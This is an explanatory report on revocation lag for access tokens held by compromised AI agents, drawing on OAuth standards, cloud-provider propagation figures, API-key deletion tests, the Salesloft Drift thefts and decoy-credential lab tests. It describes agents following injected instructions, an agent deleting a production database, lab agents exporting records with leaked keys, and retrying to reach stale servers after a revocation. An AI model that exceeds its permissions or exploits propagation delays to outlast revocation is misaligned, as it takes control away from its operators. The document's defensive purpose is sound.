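# Delayed revocation of access tokens held by compromised AI agents

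## Access tokens, registries and revocation

An access token is data that a program presents to another system to prove that it may act there. AI agents, which are programs in which a language model decides which outside tools and services to call, depend on access tokens much as other software does. When an agent goes wrong, or someone steals its token, the operator can revoke the token. But the systems that accept the token often keep accepting it for seconds or minutes after that, sometimes longer, so the agent's calls continue to succeed.

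Deactivating an application in Microsoft Entra ID, the service many organisations use to manage identities and permissions, does not revoke the access tokens it already holds. This can affect AI agents because those built with earlier versions of Copilot Studio, Microsoft's agent-building tool, may sit in Entra as ordinary applications, subject to the same policies as any other app, according to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*. Microsoft's *Deactivate an app registration* recommends deactivating an app that behaves suspiciously. The admin console then lists the app as deactivated and the app can get no new tokens, but "existing tokens remain valid until they expire". They usually expire within an hour, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Deactivating an Entra ID Application* (2026), so an agent that fetched its token two minutes before deactivation could still have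 a valid token for most of an hour.

That button stops the system from issuing new tokens but does not invalidate existing ones. Even revoked tokens can keep working because of how services check them.

### How an agent gets and uses a token

OAuth is the usual framework for managing access tokens. It lets an application obtain limited access to a service, either on a user's behalf or on its own. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) is the current draft. Under OAuth, an agent is one more client application, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation. The Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, a widely adopted standard for connecting language models to tools, likewise makes the agent's software the OAuth client and has an authorization server issue tokens for use at the tool server. The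 authorization server is the *issuer*, the service that grants, renews and revokes tokens. A *gateway* is any service that checks a token before letting a call through, whether a tool server, an API or a proxy.

An agent that files expense claims, for example, authenticates to the issuer, with the employee's consent if it acts for an employee, and receives an access token that works for a limited time. Often it also receives a refresh token, a longer-lived credential used only to obtain new access tokens. The agent's software stores these tokens and reuses the access token across calls, because fetching a new one each time would add a round trip to every call.

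The software puts the access token in a request header with every call. The Model Context Protocol (2025) already required this for every HTTP request, even within a single session, so a gateway can check each call. The gateway validates the token and either lets the call through or refuses it. Once the token's lifetime (its TTL, for "time to live") ends, the gateway refuses the token even if it is otherwise valid, and the agent sends the refresh token to the issuer in exchange for a new access token.

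Agents rely on token refresh more than a typical web app does. South notes that long-running tasks may outlast the tokens they started with. The July 2026 version of MCP documents how clients can request refresh tokens, a change the Agentic AI Foundation connects to long-lived agent work. Refresh also gives an issuer that has revoked an agent's authority a chance to enforce that decision by declining to issue a new token. Between refreshes, whether the revocation takes effect depends on what the gateway checks.

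### Tokens a gateway can check alone, and tokens it must look up

A JSON Web Token (JWT) is a short text record with the issuer's digital signature attached. Bertocci's *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* requires the record to contain the issuer, the subject, the client, the audience (the service that should accept it), the issue and expiry times, and a unique identifier. The standard recommends that the issuer sign with a private key and publish the matching public key, which lets any gateway verify the signature without sharing a secret with the issuer.

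When a JWT arrives, the gateway confirms that it is the right type of token, that the issuer's name matches, that the audience includes this gateway and that the signature is genuine. Then it compares the clock with the expiry time, allowing a little leeway, usually no more than a few minutes, for clocks that disagree. In short:

*accept* = right type **and** right issuer **and** right audience **and** genuine signature **and** *now* < *expiry* (+ leeway)

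That test does not check for revocation. Apart from the clock and the public key, every input is fixed when the token is issued, so a later change in the issuer's records cannot alter the result. The issuer could withdraw the public key, but that would invalidate every token signed with it, including those held by well-behaved agents. Bertocci's example token has a lifetime of about 245 days, judging by its two timestamps, and a gateway that ran only these checks would accept it for that whole period.

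An opaque token is a string with no readable content that points to a record held by the issuer, so a gateway can only look it up. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardised this lookup. The gateway sends the token to the issuer over an encrypted connection, and the issuer replies with a field called "active". If the field is true, the reply can also include the token's permissions, the client that holds it and its expiry time. If the token has been revoked, the field is false, and Richer advises issuers not to add a reason. Unlike the JWT check, this lookup makes the outcome of each use depend on the issuer's record.

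JaskaranK.57666 (2020), in */revoke API not working as intended*, a post on the support forum of the identity company Okta, described a web app that revoked its access token at logout. The revocation request returned a success code and introspection reported the token as inactive, but the customer's own API still accepted it. A reply explained that an API that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept a revoked token, and that it needs some way to check with Okta, which adds latency. An answer in another Okta thread, *Inactive token still works*, adds that the company's JWT verification libraries validate tokens locally by design because this needs no network call. A developer who relies on the standard library alone therefore gets a gateway that cannot detect revocation.

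The token's format does not fully determine whether a gateway detects a revocation. That depends on whether the gateway makes a fresh lookup for the call. A gateway can introspect a JWT, and a gateway that introspects can cache the reply and reuse it, which Richer allows "at the cost of liveness". API Evangelist (2026) notes that "you cannot un-sign bytes that are already in the wild" and that a signature proves the issuer made a statement, not that the statement still holds.

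Self-contained tokens are used mostly because a gateway can validate them without contacting the issuer, which saves time and keeps calls flowing when the issuer is unreachable. Bertocci notes that they are especially common where different organisations run the issuer and the gateway. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), a proposal, favours lookups instead. It describes tokens that a receiver can validate entirely offline as extremely hard or even impossible to revoke, and the latency of a lookup as acceptable in most cases. That seems right for an agent that sends payments, but less clearly so for one that makes thousands of harmless reads. In *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013) leave the choice to each provider's own risk analysis.

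### The token registry and its copies

The issuer records each opaque token in a *token registry*, which tracks which tokens are valid. An entry might hold the token's identifier, the agent it belongs to, its permissions, its expiry time and its status, either "valid" or "revoked". Revoking a token means changing its status to "revoked".

The OAuth revocation standard, by Lodderstedt and colleagues, lets the client, meaning the agent's own software, ask the issuer to revoke a token. This suits a user logging out but is not much help when the client is compromised, so an operator normally revokes tokens through the issuer's console. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a standard request that an outside party, such as a security team's incident tool, could use to have the issuer revoke all of a user's tokens at once. The OAuth standard requires issuers that follow it to support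 revocation of refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens.

"OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation" (RFC 7009) states that invalidation takes place "immediately", but its next sentence concedes that "in practice, there could be a propagation delay", during which some servers know about the change and others do not.

Revocation is delayed because issuers usually keep several copies of the registry on different machines, often on different continents. This way, lookups don't have to cross an ocean, and the failure of one machine doesn't lock out every agent. But each change takes time to spread from the copy that received it to the others.

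Suppose a registry has two copies, A in Virginia and B in Frankfurt, and both list an agent's token as valid. When the operator revokes the token, the request reaches copy A, which changes its entry to "revoked", and the console reports success. The update reaches copy B three seconds later. In those three seconds, a gateway that queries A refuses the agent's calls, while a gateway that queries B lets them through because B still lists the token as valid. Both gateways are working correctly, since they look the token up on every call, as an opaque token requires.

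These copies are *eventually consistent*, meaning that they may disagree after a change but will agree in the end if no further change is made. The definition includes no deadline. If an issuer's copies are never more than five seconds behind, that is an additional property of that system, which someone has to engineer or at least measure.

*Strong consistency*, in the sense of linearizability, is a stricter guarantee. Once the registry has confirmed a change, every later read returns it, whichever copy handles the read. In the example, the issuer would have to either withhold the console's success message until copy B could no longer return "valid", or have B check with A before answering. A lookup that overlaps with the revocation, before the registry confirms it, may still return either answer.

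Google's API keys are a simpler kind of credential than OAuth tokens, and deleting one does not revoke it everywhere at once. Leon, in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, found that some of Google's servers reject a deleted key within seconds while others accept it for minutes, even though Google's console tells users the key can no longer make requests. Leon grants that eventual consistency lets Google's services scale and stay fast, but argues that it is the wrong choice for authentication. Google closed his report without a fix, and he understands its position to be that the delay is a known property of the system and not a security problem. That position is hard to accept for a customer who has just deleted a leaked key, particularly as the console gives no sign that the key still works.

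Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, compares the problem to one in computer processors, where several cores each hold a copy of the same memory and a read should return the latest value written. He treats every token as a cached copy of a permission that existed at some earlier time. On that view, the JWT in an agent's memory is a third copy of the entry, alongside A and B, and it never receives updates. Making the registry strongly consistent doesn't help a gateway that never reads it.

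### What "compromised" covers

An agent can be compromised in three ways. First, an attacker may plant instructions in a web page or email, which the agent reads and follows as though they came from the operator. Second, the agent may malfunction with no attacker involved. Parakhin cites the Replit coding agent that deleted a production database as a case of the stale-credential problem, but it fits better as a malfunction, since the agent was using current authority. Third, an outsider may copy the token. The Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that tokens can be stolen from the client's storage or from a server's cache or logs, and *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) notes that a thief can reuse a stolen credential across many interactions while it remains valid.

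A gateway running the usual checks cannot tell these cases apart from normal work, because the token is genuine in each. If the agent is malfunctioning or following planted text, the operator can shut down its process as well as revoke the token, although Zhu and Wang (2026) caution in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that tasks the agent has already handed to other systems may continue. If the token has been copied, the operator has no process to shut down, and access ends only when gateways stop accepting the token. Binding the token to a cryptographic key that only the agent's software holds would make a copy of the token alone useless, but it would not hinder an agent following planted text, because that agent has the key.

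The *detection delay* runs from the compromise to the decision to revoke. The *revocation lag* runs from the issuer recording the revocation to the last moment any gateway accepts the token. A subtle injection might go unnoticed for days, and a one-minute lag then hardly matters, but the same lag matters a good deal when a monitor detects the compromise immediately.

### The running example

All the later arithmetic uses one invented deployment. Its figures are round numbers, not measurements, though the experiments in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) also used eight gateways. The revocation list in the table is a published record of revoked tokens, which gateways download and check locally.

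| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Agents | 10,000, of which one is compromised |
| Speed of the compromised agent | up to 20 calls a second |
| Gateways | 8 |
| Registry copies | up to 5 s behind |
| Issuer publishes the revocation list | every 30 s |
| Gateways fetch the revocation list | every 60 s |
| Access token lifetime | 900 s (15 minutes) |

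## Why a revocation takes time to reach every gateway

When the operator in the example deployment revokes the compromised agent's token, the issuer changes one entry in one copy of its registry. Each of the eight gateways checks tokens against a revocation list that it downloaded up to a minute earlier, and the issuer compiled that list from a registry copy that may have been a few seconds out of date. The agent's calls through a gateway keep succeeding until that gateway downloads a list that includes the revocation.

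### From the registry to the gateway

The issuer first commits the revocation, meaning that it writes the change to storage that survives a crash. This normally takes milliseconds, and the success message confirms only this stage. According to the Amazon Web Services (AWS) documentation for IAM, which controls permissions in an AWS account, a successful change is "committed and safely stored", but AWS must still replicate it, which can take some time. The commit itself can be late if the issuer is overloaded. Under the OAuth revocation standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues, a client that receives a "service unavailable" response must assume that the token still exists, and may try again later.

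In the standard, Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge the propagation delay and ask implementers to keep it small. They also forbid the client to use the token after the success response, but a compromised agent has no reason to obey. For self-contained tokens, they note that an issuer could achieve immediate revocation through a back-end exchange with the gateways, but nobody had standardised one by 2013. The standard therefore leaves the length of the remaining stages to providers, whose designs differ widely.

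Next, the issuer sends the change to the other copies of the registry. Distance sets a minimum delay (tens of milliseconds from Virginia to Frankfurt), but queues and batching usually add more. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* attributes the delay to sending data between servers, replication zones and Regions (AWS's term for its separate geographic areas), and to caches that return old data until it times out.

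Engineers accept this delay because local copies make authorisation faster and more available. According to AWS's page on IAM resilience, AWS handles IAM changes for all its commercial Regions in Northern Virginia, and each Region uses a read-only replica to authorise the calls made there. If a Region loses contact with Northern Virginia, long-term access keys therefore keep working there indefinitely, and customers can obtain new temporary credentials for at least 24 hours.

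The drawback is that copying has no firm time limit. Recent permission changes may be missing from a Region that is cut off, so a key deleted during the break would presumably keep working there until the connection returned. IsDown's *Outage in AWS* (2023) reproduces status notices from a milder case in December 2023, when AWS reported that IAM changes were propagating slowly while existing credentials worked normally. A server that has not received a revocation cannot distinguish the revoked credential from other existing ones.

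Gateways that validate signed tokens locally never read the registry, so the issuer has to publish revocations separately, either in a list or as individual event messages. With a list, a revocation waits for the next edition, which can take up to one publication interval, or 30 seconds in the example. The issuer could publish more often, but it would have to compile and sign every edition, and any cache between the issuer and the gateways would have to fetch each one. Event messages avoid this wait but add a queue, which can grow when an operator revokes many tokens at once, for example after a breach.

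Sending a revocation to a gateway takes a fraction of a second on a healthy network. Lost messages, retries and relays can make it take much longer. A relay can also accept a message and then fail to pass it on, which is why Liu and colleagues count storing an event and enforcing it at the gateway as separate stages.

The gateway then has to fetch the list. In the example, each gateway does so once a minute and uses its old copy in between, so a revocation published just after a download has no effect at that gateway for another 60 seconds. The interval is mostly a compromise between delay and load. Eight gateways fetching once a minute add little load. A provider with 10,000 gateways would serve about 170 downloads a second at that rate, and 10,000 a second if each gateway fetched every second, though most of those downloads would contain nothing new. A local list also lets the gateway keep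 checking tokens while the issuer is down.

Some gateways add a final delay by caching each decision for a few seconds. For an agent that makes 20 calls a second, a ten-second cache replaces 200 checks with one, which greatly reduces network traffic if every check is a request to the issuer. But if the gateway caches "valid" just before the revocation arrives, the agent can keep using the token for up to ten more seconds.

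ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) explains that Microsoft Entra in most cases evaluates its access policies only when it issues a token. A self-contained token therefore works like a cached decision that lasts until the token expires.

### Adding up the delays

In the running example, commit and transport take well under a second, and the gateways do not cache decisions. That leaves three delays.

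| Delay | Longest | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the revocation to the registry copy that feeds the list | 5 s | 2.5 s |
| Waiting for the issuer to publish the next list | 30 s | 15 s |
| Waiting for the gateway to fetch that list | 60 s | 30 s |
| Total | 95 s | 47.5 s |

The averages assume that each delay is uniform, which means that it is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and its maximum.

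The total of 47.5 seconds is the average for any one gateway. The revocation lag is longer, because it runs until the last gateway stops accepting the token. If the eight gateways fetch the list on independent schedules, the longest of their eight waits averages 8/9 of 60 seconds, or about 53 seconds. The average lag is then

2.5 + 15 + 53.3 ≈ 71 s

On average, an agent that can use only one gateway keeps its access for 47.5 seconds, and an agent that can reach all eight keeps some access for about 71 seconds. Putting every gateway on the same schedule would reduce the 71 seconds to 47.5. The gateways would then all download at the same time, which is harmless with eight gateways but not with thousands.

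Most of the maximum delay comes from how often the gateways fetch the revocation list. Fetching it every 10 seconds would reduce the maximum from 95 seconds to 45, whereas a perfectly consistent registry would reduce it by only 5 seconds. If gateways instead look up every token in the registry and cache nothing, the registry's copying delay accounts for nearly all of the lag.

The 95-second maximum also depends on every stage running on schedule. A failed download adds 60 seconds if the gateway waits for its next scheduled fetch. If the list never arrives, the token works until it expires, which can be up to 900 seconds after issue, plus any clock leeway.

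### What cloud providers document

The large cloud providers acknowledge that access changes take time to spread, but some disclose much more than others. AWS gives no figure for IAM, but its *Amazon KMS eventual consistency* gives one for KMS, the AWS service for managing encryption keys. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* lists times for several kinds of change. Microsoft gives times for continuous access evaluation, in which Entra notifies services such as Exchange Online when, for example, an administrator disables a user's account. Many of these figures are for permission changes rather than token revocations, but an operator may well use a permission change to stop an agent.

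| System and change | Usual delay | Longer delay mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| AWS IAM, any change | No figure | No figure |
| AWS KMS, any change | Less than a few seconds | Several minutes |
| Google Cloud IAM, policy edit | 2 minutes | 7 minutes or longer |
| Google Cloud IAM, group membership | Several minutes | Hours or longer |
| Microsoft Entra, critical event such as a disabled account | Near real time (the goal) | 15 minutes |
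| Microsoft Entra, access policy or group membership | 2 hours for some policy updates | 1 day |

These are estimates, and Google's are explicitly open-ended, but they show that an operator's choice of method can change the delay by hours. On Google Cloud, a policy edit typically takes effect in minutes, while removing an agent's account from a group can take hours, and even longer if the group is inside another group. Google also says that removing a member generally takes longer to propagate than adding one, although the reverse would be better for security.

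On Entra, a change of group membership can take up to a day to take effect because Entra has to replicate it to each receiving service. For urgent cases, Microsoft recommends revoking the user's sessions, which counts as a critical event and so ends access within about 15 minutes. An operator who only removes the account from a group may leave an agent with access until the next day.

The critical events that Microsoft lists for its faster route all concern user accounts, so they are relevant to an agent that works under an employee's sign-in, but they do not cover guest accounts. In sessions that use this route, Entra also issues tokens that last up to 28 hours instead of the default one hour. Microsoft says this makes applications more stable without affecting security, which seems right as long as the events arrive. If one is lost, the remaining safeguard is the token's expiry, which may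 be more than a day away.

Microsoft's system can check instantly whether a call comes from an allowed network address. The receiving service already holds a copy of the rule and can see the caller's address, so it needs no message from Entra when the address changes. A revocation takes longer because it originates with the issuer, and the gateway cannot detect it from the call itself.

Mistaken revocations also take time to undo. After an administrator re-enables a disabled account, it typically takes 15 minutes to work again in SharePoint Online and Teams, and 35 to 40 minutes in Exchange Online. An operator who suspects an agent that shares an employee's account has to weigh this delay against the risk of waiting for better evidence.

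AWS advises customers to keep IAM changes out of code that must be highly available, and to verify that a change has propagated before anything depends on it. A customer can check a new permission fairly easily by trying it until it works, although another server may still lack it. A removal is harder to verify, because one refused call shows only that one server has the change.

### How long deleted Google API keys keep working

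The providers' figures are their own estimates. Leon, who writes for the security company Aikido, tested how long Google continued to accept deleted API keys. In each of ten trials over two days, he created a key, deleted it, and sent three to five authenticated requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The time from deletion to the last accepted request ranged from nearly 8 minutes to nearly 23, with a median of around 16.

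Access declined unpredictably after a key was deleted. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. An operator who deletes a leaked key therefore cannot predict from one incident how quickly access will end in the next.

Leon also ran five trials with virtual machines in three Google regions, all sending requests with the same deleted key. In the first minute of one trial, 82% of requests from the eastern United States succeeded, compared with 60% from western Europe and 32% from Southeast Asia. Over the whole window, the median success rate was about 49% for the American and European machines and 22% for the Asian one. Leon had expected the machines furthest from the US to lose access last. He cannot explain the pattern from outside Google, partly because a machine in Singapore may not be sending its requests to servers in Singapore. Distance could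 not account for a 23-minute delay. Long-lived caches or infrequent batch updates seem more plausible, but that is a guess.

Other Google credentials stopped working much sooner after deletion. A newer type of key for Gemini, Google's AI model, took about a minute, and a service account key, which a program uses to sign in under its own identity, took about five seconds. Leon argues that Google could therefore revoke the older keys faster too. This is decent evidence because all three credential types run at Google's scale, although the older keys may depend on systems that are harder to change.

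The five-second figure does not cover the short-lived access tokens that a program can get in exchange for a service account key. Deleting the key does not revoke tokens already issued, according to Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for the deletion command. Those tokens last an hour by default, as Google Cloud explains in its guide to service account credentials. The agent could therefore keep working for most of an hour, as with a deactivated app in Entra, which is longer than any window Leon measured for API keys.

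Leon's test has limits, most of which suggest that revoked keys could keep working for longer than he measured. Ten trials from one home connection on the US East Coast cannot establish a worst case. He kept the request rate low to avoid straining Google's servers, so he would have missed any server that still accepted the key but received none of his requests. He checked again a few weeks later and concluded that a temporary network fault had not caused the delays. Keys for Google's BigQuery database and for Maps behaved the same way as Gemini keys.

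Leon recommends treating the deletion of a key as a 30-minute operation and watching the key's usage during that time. Services that create a new key for each job and delete it afterwards have to assume that every deleted key remains usable for another 23 minutes, which removes much of the benefit of using a new key for each job.

Google first closed Leon's report as "won't fix", classifying the behaviour as intended and a fix as infeasible, according to Aikido's account as relayed by the security company Bitdefender. The claim of infeasibility seems inconsistent with the five-second deletion of service account keys. By 22 May 2026 Google had reopened the report as a P0 bug, a label for the most urgent problems, so Leon's measurements from spring 2026 may no longer hold.

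Leon also cites a window of about four seconds on AWS. Even a window that short is a reason to make sure a revoked party has no permission to change its own revocation.

### Why uneven delays reward retrying

When some servers still accept a revoked token and others refuse it, a client that keeps trying has a good chance of getting through. Suppose that a fraction *s* of the servers is stale, meaning that the revocation has not reached them, and that a load balancer sends each request to a server at random, independently of the previous ones. The probability that at least one of *n* requests succeeds is

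*P* = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*

If 5% of servers are stale, a single request has a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding, and the probability that at least one of 60 requests succeeds is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. The agent in the running example makes up to 20 calls a second, so it can send 60 in three seconds. If only 1% of servers are stale, it needs about 300 calls, or 15 seconds, to reach the same probability. Updating 99% of the servers quickly therefore gives little protection if the last 1% take several minutes.

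An operator who tests the token by hand can miss the stale servers for the same reason. If 5% of servers are stale, a single test call is refused 95% of the time, and ten test calls are all refused about 60% of the time. The operator could easily conclude that the revocation is complete while some of the agent's calls are still succeeding.

The harm an agent can do while a few servers are still stale depends on its task. Deleting a database or sending a payment can take only one accepted call. Copying thousands of files takes many, so a partial revocation seriously slows the agent down. With 5% of servers stale, it gets about one call through each second instead of 20.

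The formula assumes random routing, which real systems may not use. Load balancers often send the same client to the same server, and the regional differences in Leon's results suggest that a client's location affected which servers it reached. With fixed routing, an agent assigned to a stale server succeeds on every call until the update arrives there, while an agent assigned to an up-to-date server fails however often it retries. The average success rate across many agents could be the same under random and fixed routing, but a particular agent's access would be quite different.

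Retrying at another gateway helps the agent only if that gateway leads to the same tool. If the example deployment has its payment tool behind a single gateway, the agent loses access to payments once that gateway has the new list, even if the other seven still accept its token. If all eight gateways lead to the payment tool, the agent can keep using it until the last gateway has the new list.

An agent may keep retrying without instructions from an attacker. AWS recommends that KMS clients retry automatically after a short wait, because slow propagation can cause unexpected errors. Client libraries usually do not retry when access is denied, but a language model that receives "access denied" in a tool's reply may call the tool again.

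## How much a compromised agent can do before it is cut off

In the running example, a revoked token keeps working at one gateway or another for up to 95 seconds. The compromised agent makes up to 20 calls a second, so it can make 1,900 calls after the issuer has recorded the revocation. If the gateways never check for revocation, the token works until it expires, and an agent that had just received a fresh 15-minute token could make 18,000 calls. Both figures come from the same formula:

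*exposure* = *call rate* × *revocation lag*

With the average lag of about 71 seconds, the exposure is about 1,420 calls.

### How fast agents make calls

Parakhin also multiplies the call rate by a length of time, using the token's lifetime in place of the lag. He concedes that the arithmetic is elementary, but argues that the call rate is a security parameter that work on access control for people had no reason to consider. In a 60-second window, a person making one request a second gets 60 requests through, while an agent making 100 a second gets 6,000 through.

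One action a second is fast for a person. Lane (2026), in *A Stolen Token Is Useless. A Stale One Still Works*, reports the writer Michał Piszczek's estimate that a person manages two or three meaningful actions in 30 seconds. The table applies both rates, and some faster ones, to the running example.

| Who holds the token | Calls per second | In 95 s | In 900 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, Piszczek's estimate | about 0.1 | 6 to 10 | 60 to 90 |
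| Person, Parakhin's estimate | 1 | 95 | 900 |
| Agent in the running example | 20 | 1,900 | 18,000 |
| Fast script or many agents | 100 | 9,500 | 90,000 |

A single language-model agent usually makes calls at a rate much closer to the person's than to the script's. It is limited to roughly one call a second because the model has to generate text before each call. It can be far slower, and Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, recorded about six calls a minute from a small model on local hardware. Even at one call a second per agent, reaching 20 calls a second takes either a script or about 20 agents working in parallel with the same token.

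A thief who has copied the token will probably use a script, which can send requests without the delay of running a model. The network and any rate limits the gateways impose are then the main limits on speed.

Rate limits also reduce exposure. Capping the agent at two calls a second would cut the calls it can make during the 95-second revocation lag from 1,900 to 190, the same reduction as shortening the lag to 9.5 seconds. The eight gateways would have to share one cap, because separate caps would let the agent make 16 calls a second in total. The cap would also slow well-behaved agents, some of which need short bursts of speed.

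### What a single call can do

The number of calls is a poor measure of harm, since a single call can delete a database. Piszczek's version of the formula multiplies the number of calls by their average irreversible impact. Where nobody can estimate that impact honestly, he would leave it out and report only the number of actions at risk. That seems the better default, since an average is misleading when one call in a thousand does nearly all the damage.

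When a single call can delete a database, reducing the revocation lag from 95 seconds to five hardly helps. An agent making 20 calls a second makes one every 50 milliseconds, so a revocation would have to reach the gateway within that time to stop the next call. Parakhin considers this unattainable in practice for fast agents. Withholding permission to delete, or requiring a person to approve each deletion, protects the database better than faster revocation does.

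If a compromised agent copies one file per call at 20 calls per second, revoking its token one second sooner stops it from copying 20 files. But many services offer bulk operations, and one bulk request can copy everything.

### Detection delay and revocation lag

The agent can also act before anyone decides to revoke its token. Ignoring the moment between that decision and the issuer recording it, the total is

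*calls after compromise* = *call rate* × (*detection delay* + *revocation lag*)

At 20 calls a second and with the maximum lag of 95 seconds:

| Detection delay | Calls before the decision | Calls during the lag | Lag's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 200 | 1,900 | 90% |
| 1 minute | 1,200 | 1,900 | 61% |
| 1 hour | 72,000 | 1,900 | 2.6% |
| 1 day | 1,728,000 | 1,900 | 0.1% |

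The revocation lag accounts for most of the time before a compromised agent is cut off only if detection takes less than 95 seconds. A person who has to read an alert, investigate it and open the issuer's console will rarely be that quick.

Leaked credentials often stay valid for far longer than a day. The security company Truffle Security scanned a snapshot of 224 million public code repositories and tested the credentials it found in July 2026. *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (Truffle Security, 2026) reports that 543,699 credentials still worked and that the median one had been public for 784 days. That median excludes credentials revoked before the test, so it overstates how long a typical leak lasts. *Keys on Doormats* (Durumeric, 2026) found 1,748 exposed credentials across 10 million websites, and they often persisted for months or years.

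Most of these credentials presumably belong to ordinary software, but agents use the same kinds of credentials, and nothing about an agent makes its owner notice a leak sooner.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025, a thief used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from hundreds of companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, a Salesloft chatbot that companies connected to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. CyberScoop called Drift an AI agent in the headline of *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*. The thief relied on copied tokens, and Drift itself did not misbehave.

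According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, which gives the findings of the security firm Mandiant, the thief accessed Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June. The thief then got into Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens for customers' connected services.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the dates of the wider campaign. Cloudflare (2025), a network services company and one of the victims, published a detailed log of its own case.

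| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 August | Earliest known activity against Salesforce customers |
| 9 August | Thief reads email in a few Google Workspace accounts with other Drift tokens |
| 12 August | Thief first enters Cloudflare's Salesforce account |
| 17 August | Thief copies the text of Cloudflare's support cases |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's Salesforce tokens |
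| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 28 August | Google confirms the theft of the email tokens |

The thief took some case data from Cloudflare on 13 August, then spent days studying the account before copying the rest, so earlier detection could have helped a great deal. Faster propagation would not have helped, because the thief's last recorded activity there was on 17 August, three days before the revocation.

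The final theft took a single bulk job, which ran for 3 minutes and 22 seconds. If a monitor had flagged the job as it started and the operator had revoked the token at once, a 95-second lag would still have kept the token valid for almost half that time. Revocation might not have stopped the job even with no lag, because the thief had already submitted it.

Larsen and colleagues say the campaign ran until "at least" 18 August, so the thief could still have been copying data from other victims when revocation began on the 20th. For those victims, a lag of minutes could have mattered. For the email tokens, 19 days passed between the known use and Google's confirmation, and a propagation delay of seconds is trivial by comparison.

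The response also depended on how each customer had connected Drift. Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens centrally by rotating the client keys it managed. Customers who had connected services with their own API keys had to revoke those keys themselves at each provider. Clari/Salesloft was still urging them to do so in early September. Those keys stayed valid until each customer read the notice and acted on it.

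### The Replit database deletion

The Replit coding agent's authority was still current when it deleted the production database, although Parakhin treats the incident as a stale-credential case. No one had revoked that authority, so a registry that propagated revocations instantly would not have prevented the deletion.

The case supports the narrower point that an agent with permission to delete a database can do its worst damage before anyone notices a problem. The useful controls are those that apply before the delete call, such as separate credentials for test and production systems.

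### Decoy credentials that trigger revocation

When detection is automatic, revocation can take longer than detection. One way to detect a compromise automatically is to plant a decoy credential, a fake key that gives no access to anything real. A legitimate program should have no reason to use it, so a gateway can treat its first use as a sign of compromise and block the client without waiting for a person.

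Ghifiardi tested this on language-model agents in an isolated lab. The target was a mock service that held invented records and had a deliberate flaw, a debugging page that displayed the real key. He first placed decoys elsewhere in the service. A model with 9.7 billion parameters ignored them, read the real key from the debugging page and exported the records in six calls.

He then removed the leak and put a decoy key on the debugging page, where the agent was likely to look. He ran 60 sessions with a smaller model, 20 in each of three set-ups.

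| Set-up | Sessions in which the agent exported the records | Sessions in which the gateway blocked it |
|---|---|---|
| Real key leaked | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak removed, decoy added | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the leak was enough to prevent all the thefts. The decoy served to identify the attacking agent and cut it off, which would matter if that agent held other, valid credentials.

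In a test on Google Cloud, Ghifiardi gave an attacking client a valid token and had it log in to a decoy server. The gateway refused the client's next export within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login, although the token was still valid. A legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. An earlier version of the gateway took 266 milliseconds, but two single measurements are too few to show how much the time varies.

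On 14 November 2026, Ghifiardi ran groups of agents against the gateway. In one run, three of the five attacking agents used the decoy key, and the gateway blocked them 39, 54 and 59 seconds after serving the bait. It denied their 58 later requests, including attempts to reuse the decoy key minutes later, while other agents kept their access. No agent stole any records in that run, but this is weak evidence for the defence because all 90 export requests went to an address that did not exist.

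The times of 39 to 59 seconds are almost entirely detection delay. The same gateway detected the key's use and enforced the block, with no registry copies or lists in between, so it could act as soon as an agent used the key. If the running example used the same decoy and an agent took 54 seconds to try it, the revocation could take another 95 seconds to reach all eight gateways, which would be nearly two thirds of the total time.

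Decoys can also catch legitimate agents. In a different run, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but fetched the debugging page, used the key it found there instead and lost its access. Ghifiardi concludes that use of a decoy is strong evidence but not proof, and recommends responses that an operator can reverse. His gateway blocks a client for 15 minutes. This seems a sensible compromise, because a language model may try any key that looks useful, even when no attacker is involved.

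The lab had one target and small models, so the capture times may not apply to stronger agents. A more capable model might use the decoy sooner, or recognise it and leave it alone.

### From finding a leaked credential to revoking it

Someone who finds a leaked token often has no authority to revoke it. They have to work out who owns it, contact the owner and wait. GitHub removes those steps for its own tokens by letting anyone who finds one submit it to a public revocation service without signing in (GitHub, 2026). In March 2026 it extended the service to cover OAuth app tokens and several credentials that GitHub apps use.

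When someone submits a valid token to GitHub, GitHub automatically revokes it, records the revocation in the owner's security log and emails the owner. Someone who finds tokens can submit up to 1,000 per request and make 60 requests an hour, for a maximum of 60,000 tokens an hour. GitHub cannot reactivate a revoked token, so the owner of a working agent has to create a new token for it. A malicious person could interrupt the agent by submitting its token, but anyone holding the token could usually do more harm by using it.

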